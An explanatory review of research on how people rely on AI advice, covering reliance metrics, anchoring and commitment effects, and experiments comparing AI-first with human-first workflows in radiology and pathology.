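# How the order and presentation of AI advice affect human reliance on it

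## What counts as relying on AI advice, and how is it measured?

AI advice is an AI system's suggested answer on a case that a person will decide. Judges get such advice on bail, lenders on loans and doctors on scans, and they can follow or overrule it. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction study how far people follow AI advice, and whether the order and form in which it arrives change their decisions.

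A radiologist is reading a chest X-ray, and the hospital's software has flagged a patch on the left lung as possible pneumonia. As long as the software does not diagnose on its own, its output is advice that a physician can accept or reject (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The screen's designer had to decide whether the flag appears as soon as the image opens or only after the radiologist has typed in a finding, and whether it appears alone or with a confidence score, a heat map or a written reason. The designer also had to decide whether the radiologist must first wait, ask for the advice or commit to a view, or need not do anything. These choices don't change how accurate the AI is, but they may change what goes into the patient's record.

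In an *AI-first workflow* (also called one-step, concurrent or ex ante), the person sees the advice before or while forming a judgement. In a *human-first workflow* (two-step, sequential or update), the person records a provisional judgement, sees the advice, and may then revise the judgement. Laboratory researchers tend to favour the human-first workflow. Many workplaces instead show the AI's answer straight away because this is simpler and can save time, as Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*.

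### Reliance, trust and agreement

Reliance on AI advice is a behaviour, defined by how far the advice changes a person's decision. It is easy to confuse with trust, which is an attitude, and with agreement, which may have nothing to do with the advice. For example, a radiologist who reports pneumonia after an AI suggests it might have made the same diagnosis without the AI.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take their definition of trust from older research on automation: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The one in this study asked people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Schemmer and colleagues also point out that people can rely on advice without trusting its source, as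 when a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

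*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed earlier experiments on automation and found that the correlations between trust and dependence were quite low on average. In a newer experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a scale of trust and intention to rely were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation. The correlation was moderate (r = .425), and the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following.

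Trust and reliance sometimes move separately. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily, partly because asking a human expert had social drawbacks. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants followed the automation more as its reliability rose and less as it fell, but their trust ratings did not track these changes. Trust scores are therefore weak evidence about behaviour, and showing that an interface raises trust does not show that it changes people's decisions.

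Agreeing with an AI is not always the same as relying on it. A radiologist who agrees with an AI's pneumonia flag may have seen the pneumonia unaided, so the flag made no difference. Many experiments report an *agreement fraction*, the share of final answers that match the AI's, which counts both people whom the advice persuaded and people who already had the same answer. Researchers usually address this with the *switch fraction*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's. To compute it, a researcher must know the initial answer.

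### Numerical estimates

The study of advice is older than AI. Psychologists have long used a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, receives an estimate from an "advisor", and then gives a final one. When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

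Suppose a radiologist estimates a child's bone age at 120 months, sees the software's estimate of 140, and settles on 126. The radiologist moved 6 months toward an estimate that was 20 months away, so the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the radiologist ignored the advice, and 1 means the radiologist adopted it outright.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023) pooled 346 effects from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. Only the adviser's description independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. Age, gender and the individualism of the culture had no detectable effect.

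The average weight on advice across the meta-analysis was 39%. Averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error, so a weight near 50% makes sense when the adviser is about as good as the judge. Most people give advice less weight than that, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. The habit may be stronger than the average suggests, because the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias and because researchers conventionally score a judge who moves away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. The advisers in these studies include people as well as algorithms, so the figures describe advice-taking in general.

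The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. It therefore can't measure reliance on advice that confirms what someone already thinks.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Pneumonia or no pneumonia is not a matter of degree, so the weight of advice does not help much. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a substitute that many later experiments use. They set aside the cases in which the person's provisional judgement already matches the advice, because nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the AI. That leaves the disagreements, and in a yes-or-no task exactly one of the two parties is right. There are four ways such a case can end:

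| Provisional judgement | AI advice | The person switches to the advice | The person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two rates follow, one for each row.

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong

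Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user of advice scores 1 on both. They have to be read together, because a person can score 1 on either without any *discrimination*, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who ignores the AI completely scores 1 for self-reliance and 0 for AI reliance, and someone who obeys it completely scores the reverse. Discrimination shows up only if people switch to the AI's advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

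In the original experiment, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, 16 reviews each, and then saw a text classifier's verdict. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Among participants who saw the verdict with no explanation, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That is hard to reconcile with the first figure, because a self-reliance of 72% means that people switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Mostly they kept their first answer. Their accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

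### One hundred X-rays

A made-up example helps distinguish the measures. A radiologist working alone is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on 80, and their errors are independent, so both are right on 56 (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6. The AI alone is right on 24, and the radiologist alone on 14. The radiologist judges each case before seeing the AI's advice. When they disagree, the radiologist switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 24 cases where the AI is right and in 4 of the 14 where it is wrong.

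| Radiologist alone | AI | Cases | Final answer matches the AI | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 78 |

The final score is 78, which is higher than the radiologist's alone but lower than the AI's alone (80). Perfect discrimination would mean taking the AI's answer in all 24 cases where only the AI was right and keeping the first answer in all 14 where only the radiologist was right, for a score of 94. *Complementarity* means that human and AI together are more accurate than either is separately, which here requires a score of at least 81.

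The agreement fraction is coincidentally also 78%, the same as the score. Agreement that high makes the radiologist look very dependent on the software, but the advice changed only 16 decisions. The switch fraction among disagreements is 16/38, or 42%. Relative AI reliance is 12/24, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 10/14, or 71%.

Whether this radiologist mainly overrelies or underrelies depends on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten followed what they call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer. By that measure, the radiologist ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 10 of the 20 cases where the AI erred, an overreliance rate of 50%, and rejected correct advice in 12 of 80 cases, an underreliance rate of 15%. Overreliance looks like the bigger problem. Another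 ten experiments used the rates of Schemmer and colleagues, which exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. By those rates, overreliance is 4/14, or 29%, and underreliance is 12/24, or 50%, so underreliance looks like the bigger problem. Readers comparing "overreliance" across papers should therefore check the denominators first.

Accuracy alone does not measure reliance either. A radiologist who switched in 17 of the 24 cases and 7 of the 14 would score 80, the same as one who always followed the AI, despite behaving quite differently. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that this can affect evaluations of design changes, because two interfaces can look equally effective when one makes people override the AI more and the other makes them override it less.

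### Too little reliance, or reliance in the wrong places?

The radiologist in the example scores 16 points below the ideal of 94, partly from taking the advice too rarely and partly from taking it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a way to separate these two losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They were responding to a contradiction in the literature. When a team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, the human seems to have relied on the AI too little, yet researchers who looked at individual errors often attributed them to accepting wrong advice.

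One approach defines the *reliance level* as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. It then compares the person's score with those of three imaginary rational decision-makers.

The *baseline* is the score from always using the same source, human or AI, whichever is better. In the example it is 80, from always following the AI. The *benchmark* is the score of someone who sees the case, the provisional judgement and the advice, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. If the X-rays hold enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 94, so combining human and AI could add at most 14 points to the baseline.

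The third score is that of a rational decision-maker who must adopt the advice exactly as often as the real person did. The radiologist adopted it 16 times, so the constrained decision-maker also adopts it 16 times, but only in cases where the AI is right. This gives a score of 56 + 16 + 14 = 86. The drop from 94 to 86 is the *reliance loss*, which comes from adopting advice in 42% of disagreements when the ideal was 24/38, or 63%. The drop from 86 to 78 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from adopting wrong advice four times. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 14-point gap so that experiments with different tasks can be compared, which here gives 0.57 for both. The two sum to more than 1 because the radiologist scored below the baseline.

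The radiologist does have some discrimination. Adopting advice in 16 disagreements at random would give about 74 on average.

The benchmark depends on how well it can be told from the cases whether the person or the AI is right. If nothing on the X-rays separated good advice from bad, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, and the benchmark would fall to 80. Real data do not directly show the benchmark's true value. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound, which treats every observed case as if its answer were knowable. They confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together.

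They then reanalysed published experiments. In a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, also on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no interface could have produced much complementarity. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this overreliance had undermined the benefit of explanations. In the reanalysis, however, the reliance loss was close to zero. Nearly all the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so making people more or less willing to follow the AI overall would have helped very little.

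### When the first answer is missing

Researchers can directly compute the weight of advice, the switch fraction, the two reliance rates, and the reliance and discrimination losses only if they know what a person thought before seeing the advice. A human-first workflow records that first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used one. Researchers can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer, as an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did for the 206 trials where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58).

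Asking for the first answer, however, may change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues point to anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees or gives influences their final judgement. A radiologist who has typed "no pneumonia" may then defend that answer. The request may also affect how people see the adviser. In the automation experiment where trust did not follow reliability, participants answered before they received the advice. An earlier experiment without that step found that trust did change, and the extra answer is one possible explanation for the difference.

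The AI may also influence a person's provisional judgement. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people classify fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue, first unaided and then with advice. They noticed that repeated exposure to the AI could influence the answers people gave *before* seeing its advice on a new patient. If someone has learned to answer as the AI does and so agrees with it at the outset, the reliance rates exclude that case.

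In an AI-first workflow, the researcher sees only the advice and the final answer. For the hundred X-rays, the researcher would know that 78 answers matched the AI but could not tell from those answers alone which 16 of them the advice had changed. Tejeda and colleagues showed that reliance can still be estimated if people also do some of the work without the AI.

Their 60 AI-first participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as chair, bear and airplane. Blocks of 48 images with the AI's suggestions on screen alternated with blocks of 16 images without them. The blocks without AI revealed how good each participant was and how hard each image was. From these the researchers estimated θ (theta), the probability that a given person would get a given image right unaided, using a standard model from educational testing:

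log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

Here a is the person's ability, d relates to the image's difficulty, and s measures how sharply the image separates more able people from less able ones.

For the blocks with AI they assumed that the person forms an unaided answer privately. If it matches the advice, the person keeps it. If it differs, the person switches with probability α (alpha), and α is the hidden reliance they were after. When the AI is right, a person can end up right in two ways, by knowing the answer or by not knowing it and switching:

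P(final answer right) = θ + (1 − θ) × α

We know θ from the unaided blocks and can calculate the left-hand side from the data, so we can solve for α. In the example of the hundred X-rays, the radiologist's final answer is right in 68 of the 80 cases where the AI is right, or 85%, compared with 70% unaided. This gives α = (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.5. The result matches the earlier 12 out of 24, but doesn't require recording provisional judgements. The same method gives 4 out of 14 for the 20 cases where the AI is wrong.

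The real estimation was more elaborate. Tejeda and colleagues let α vary with the person's confidence, the AI's displayed confidence and the accuracy of the classifier, and fitted everything at once with Bayesian statistics. To check the result they ran 75 other people through a human-first version and counted the switches directly. The inferred and the observed patterns had the same shape, with some differences in size: people switched most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they switched more for better classifiers. (Final accuracy was similar under the two workflows.)

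The method requires someone to do a share of the cases without help, which a hospital may not want. Participants also learned the right answer after every image, which taught them how far to rely on the AI, and radiologists seldom get that feedback. More fundamentally, the method assumes that a person who sees the AI's answer beside an image still forms the judgement they would have formed alone. If the flag on the lung stops the radiologist from examining the rest of the film, the estimate of α will include the result as a switch, although the radiologist never had a first answer to switch from.

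## Why would the order of advice and judgement change a decision?

An AI flag that appears with the X-ray can sway a radiologist who has no opinion yet, while one who has already typed in a finding may be reluctant to change it. Psychologists studied both effects long before hospitals used AI, mostly in experiments that used trivia questions, lines on cards and other people's guesses.

### When the advice comes first

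*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic experiment on anchoring. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found that high and low anchors moved people's answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias.

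Psychologists agree much less about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) proposed instead that people test whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. This resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with what one already suspects. On this account, a radiologist who sees "pneumonia" on the screen looks for signs of pneumonia, finds some, and examines the rest of the chest less closely.

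That is a plausible story about AI-first workflows, but the theory behind it is in trouble. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, consider the 1999 account refuted by later experiments. They also tested the older idea of adjustment that stops too soon, which implies that people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. In four experiments with 898 people, they found no such effect. In one, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either double or half the true length. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones, but the gap was not significantly larger for people who had to answer in about half the time. (Two of the four experiments produced little or no anchoring, so they were weak tests.)

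*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, did find that judgements shifted more towards the advice under time stress. The difference may arise because AI advice, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, carries information. It may be sensible for a rushed pathologist to rely more on a good adviser.

Seeing advice first can push people away from it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) compared the two orders in *Pushing away from representative advice*, using advice from other people. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed the age of someone in a photograph. Half received the advice before they saw the photograph, and half guessed first and could revise after seeing the advice. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually sensible. People who saw it first had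 less confidence in it and moved away from it, so fewer of their answers ended up close to it. In another experiment, people who saw advice first were also more likely to search for additional cues, which confirmation bias would not predict.

A further experiment with 1,232 people added bad advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. This time, the advice-first group stayed too close to the advice. People who guessed first were more accurate overall, although both orders were better than no advice. Drifting away from good advice probably matters more for bone ages and risk percentages than for yes-or-no findings such as pneumonia, because people can adjust a number slightly but can only accept or reject a yes-or-no finding.

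### When the judgement comes first

People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. (The right answer is 40,320.)

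Research on advice has a corresponding finding, egocentric discounting, in which people give their own opinion more weight than someone else's advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, made it one of the two central ideas in their account of how people use advice. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then showed them their own answers next to another student's. Although accurate final answers earned a bonus, the students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half the weight.

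Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. This would also explain why students who knew more discounted the advice more. People also gave less weight to advice that was further from their first answer, but *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites research in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

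Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that egocentric discounting can occur even when people are not asked for a provisional judgement. They asked students to estimate the calories in various foods with the help of several other people's estimates. Some students knew what the food was. Others saw only a letter, so they could not form an opinion of their own. The students who knew the food were more confident (56% against about 47%) but less accurate, with an average error of 76 calories against 66. The gap in accuracy was almost the same whether or not the researchers had asked for a first estimate. A trained radiologist will form some opinion on seeing the film, so discounting can occur in an AI-first workflow too.

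In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's third experiment, some students made an estimate from the advice alone, then learned what the food was and could revise. They were more accurate than students who had known the food from the start. This seems to contradict Rader and colleagues, who found that people did better when they judged before seeing advice. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel gave students five estimates at once. The average of those estimates was far more accurate than a typical student's guess, so it helped to keep students' own opinions out of their first estimates.

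People may hold to a judgement more firmly if they have recorded it than if they have merely formed it. In the mid-1950s, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked students to match the lengths of lines while lights showed what three other students had supposedly answered. The lights were unanimously wrong on 24 of 36 trials. Students who simply gave their answers made an average of 5.92 errors in the direction of the group. Students who first wrote their answer on an erasable pad made 3.90, and those who wrote it on paper made 1.37. Signing the paper and handing it in made no further difference (1.38), and Deutsch and Gerard suspected this was because the students who wrote on unsigned paper felt that others could see it. A radiologist's finding, typed into a hospital's records under the radiologist's name, is more like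 the signed sheet than the erasable pad.

The experiment cannot show whether commitment helps people resist bad advice in particular. The group was wrong whenever it disagreed with the evidence, so sticking to the first answer was always the right policy.

People may defend a commitment because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding information that conflicts with what they have done. In Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, students rated eight products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, chose one of two to keep, and then rated all eight again. When the two products had similar initial ratings, the rejected one lost about two-thirds of a point on an eight-point scale. Part of that drop may be an artefact, since a choice can reveal a preference that the first rating missed. If the theory carries over to diagnosis, a radiologist who has just typed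 "no pneumonia" will find the AI's flag less convincing than if they had seen it before making a judgement.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that commitment to a first answer explains their results. The students in their study answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy, so they had little reason to defend their first answers, but they still discounted the advice. Commitment may matter more in a hospital, where colleagues can see the first answer.

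People may also keep their first answer because changing it takes work. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compare reopening a finished analysis to returning to a task after an interruption. The radiologist has to go back to the film and reconsider findings that seemed settled. Fogliato and colleagues also cite evidence that people regret a decision more after reversing it, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

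### Judging the AI instead of its advice

All these accounts assume that people consider each piece of advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people often don't, because checking every suggestion takes effort. Instead, they form a general view of whether the AI is good and apply it from case to case. They may then treat an explanation attached to the advice only as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever its content.

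A person's rule for when to follow advice may rest on a few early cases. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A radiologist who sees the software make two obvious mistakes in the first week may ignore it for a long time.

If people work this way, asking for a provisional judgement helps only if it makes them examine the case. Someone who has decided that the AI is usually right can enter a hasty guess and then switch to the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues therefore treat asking for a judgement first as a kind of cognitive forcing, along with delaying the advice and showing it only on request.

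The table shows what each mechanism predicts if a hospital moves from an AI-first to a human-first workflow for yes-or-no findings.

| Mechanism | Overreliance | Underreliance | Time | Confidence in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the advice | Falls | Rises | Little change | Falls when the AI disagrees |
| Knowing one's own reasons best | Falls slightly, since people form views in either workflow | Rises slightly | Little change | Little change |
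| Commitment and dissonance | Falls | Rises | Little change | Rises, as people defend their first answer |
| Cost of reopening a case | Falls | Rises | Longer only if people reopen the case | Little change |
| A general rule about the AI | Falls if people examine the case | Little change | Longer if people examine the case | Follows the AI's reputation |

The time people take suggests that they seldom reconsider a case once they have judged it. Fogliato and colleagues were surprised to find that veterinary radiologists who had to give provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's answers took no longer than those who saw the answers at once. The first group also rarely revised their diagnoses when the AI disagreed.

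### Readiness and discrimination

Four of the five mechanisms predict less overreliance and more underreliance. This happens when people become less willing to follow advice in general without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Becoming less willing to follow advice affects accuracy very differently from becoming better at judging it.

The radiologist with the hundred X-rays worked human-first and scored 78. Suppose an AI-first workflow makes the same radiologist adopt the AI's answer more often when they disagree, whether the AI is right or wrong.

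| | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 12 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Wrong advice adopted | 4 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Final answers that match the AI | 78 | 88 |
| Final answers that are right | 78 | 80 |

Agreement with the AI rises by ten points, but accuracy by only two. The radiologist adopts the AI's answer in ten more cases, which corrects six mistakes and introduces four. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the reliance loss falls from 8 points to 2 because the radiologist now follows the AI about as often as would be ideal. The discrimination loss grows from 8 points to 12 because more of the adopted advice is wrong.

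Suppose a different design keeps the number of switches at 16 but improves discrimination, so that the radiologist adopts right advice in 15 cases and wrong advice in one. Agreement stays at 78, but accuracy rises to 84. Replacing a switch to wrong advice with a switch to right advice adds two correct answers, regardless of how accurate the AI is. A researcher who measured only agreement would see a large effect in the AI-first design and none in this one.

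Greater readiness to follow the AI has no such guaranteed benefit. If there are D disagreements, the AI is right in a share q of them, and people become more likely to switch by the same amount r whether the advice is right or wrong, then:

change in correct answers = D × q × r − D × (1 − q) × r = D × r × (2q − 1)

This is positive when the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements and negative when it is right in fewer than half. In a yes-or-no task, the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements exactly when it is more accurate than the person overall, because when they agree, they are either both right or both wrong.

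The next table keeps the example's switching rates and 38 disagreements, and changes only how often the AI is right in them.

| AI right in disagreements | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 38 (26%) | 84 | 66 | 81 | 75.5 |
| 17 of 38 (45%) | 77 | 73 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| 24 of 38 (63%) | 70 | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| 31 of 38 (82%) | 63 | 87 | 76.5 | 82.3 |

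Human-first is better in the top two rows and AI-first in the bottom two. The break-even point is about 53% rather than 50% because, in this example, the AI-first workflow raises adoption of wrong advice by 29 percentage points and right advice by 25. Real people would probably switch more or less often as they learned how good the AI was, which would narrow the differences. Still, two well-run experiments could reach opposite conclusions about the better order just because one used a stronger AI or weaker participants.

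It is less clear whether order can also improve discrimination. The best evidence for it here comes from Rader and colleagues, whose participants made better use of good advice and resisted bad advice more when they had guessed first. They could check the advice against their own guess, trusting it if it was close and tending to ignore it if it was far away. A radiologist facing a yes-or-no disagreement has no such distance to judge by, only a sense of how clear the film was. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, where the average weight of advice was 0.51, participants moved their assessments towards the AI's suggestions whether following them would improve the assessments or make them worse.

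## Do doctors rely less on AI when they must diagnose first?

Doctors who see a wrong AI suggestion from the start often adopt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each X-ray came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the supposed AI look reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

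| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch expected wrong AI suggestions to sway beginners but told Inside Precision Medicine that their effect on radiologists with an average of more than 15 years of experience was a surprise.

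These gaps probably overstate the harm. As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers did not compare these results with unaided readings, so some of the 12 images may have been hard to grade even without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. That count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

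Wrong advice can also make doctors look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was lower in those cases (39% against 71%). They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In about 7% of consultations, inaccurate advice led them to abandon an initially correct assessment. This rate is far below the gaps in the mammography experiment, partly because the mammography figures come only from cases with wrong advice.

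*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has read the image. This safeguard could also lead doctors to dismiss correct advice.

### Forty dogs and 33 findings

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven radiologists worked AI-first and eight human-first.

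The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more with a red triangle. The human-first group saw the scores and flags only after recording their provisional judgements and clicking a button.

Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group (p = 0.04). Most of this agreement was on absent findings, since the AI flagged only 11% of findings and only 7% were present. The flagged findings are more informative. The AI-first group reported 71% of them and the human-first group 65% (p = 0.07). The groups reported similar shares of the unflagged findings (7% and 8%).

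Fogliato and colleagues also checked for a jump in reporting at the 60% threshold. A finding scored at 59% should be about as likely to be present as one scored at 61%, but only the second gets a flag. If radiologists report the second much more often, the flag itself is probably influencing them. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the human-first group. In the raw data, the AI-first group reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% just above it, while the human-first group reported 25% and 40%.

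The human-first group's jump is surprisingly large, because its members made their provisional judgements without flags and seldom changed them. Some of the jump may come from real differences between the findings on either side of the line, or from the shape of the fitted curve. The 13-point difference between the two groups' jumps is therefore a better estimate of the effect of showing the flags early.

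The most striking result is how rarely the radiologists in the human-first group revised their judgements. They changed 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those that had initially disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the 70 changes, a radiologist added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 a radiologist removed one that it had not flagged.

These counts give a rough idea of how much the order mattered. The eight human-first radiologists together judged about 1,160 flagged findings, so the 47 additions raised the share they reported by about four points, from 61% to 65%. The AI-first group reported 71%. If both groups would have reported the same share without AI, the flags raised that share by about ten points when shown first, compared with about four when shown second.

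The early flags had less effect on findings that needed immediate medical care. When the AI flagged these critical findings, the AI-first group reported 67% of them and the human-first group reported 65%. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into diagnosing critical findings. In the survey afterwards, most respondents said the AI had helped them most with minor or incidental findings. Early flags also had more effect on findings that radiologists often disagree about (73% against 64%) and made almost no difference for the rest. These comparisons are more tentative because the researchers chose them after seeing the main results.

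Following the AI more did little to improve accuracy. The AI was right on 94% of findings, the AI-first group on 91% and the human-first group on 90%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. Separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong is more useful. Fogliato and colleagues did this for the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most, where the correct answer was more certain.

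| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

We would expect this pattern if seeing the AI's advice first makes people more willing to follow it without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The estimates in the second row are uncertain, with standard errors of two and four points.

The groups also differed in when they wanted a second opinion from a colleague. Radiologists could mark each finding for which they would seek one in their daily work. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the human-first group 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI agreed that a finding was present, the pattern reversed, with 1% in the AI-first group and 3% in the human-first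 group. The AI-first group seems to have treated disagreement with the AI as a reason for doubt and agreement as reassurance. However, some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few people account for much of the difference.

Radiologists who saw the AI's answers first also liked the tool more. They called it useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% in the human-first group, and the gap widened as the experiment went on. They were also more likely to feel that the AI had made them faster, with an average rating of 4.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.5 in the human-first group, though both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The human-first group often spent little time reviewing the AI's answers, so this second step may have felt like a burden without taking long.

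The experiment was small, and before analysing the data, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. They used one-sided tests for agreement and set their significance level at 0.1 rather than the usual 0.05. The result for flagged findings (p = 0.07) is significant at 0.1 but would not be at 0.05.

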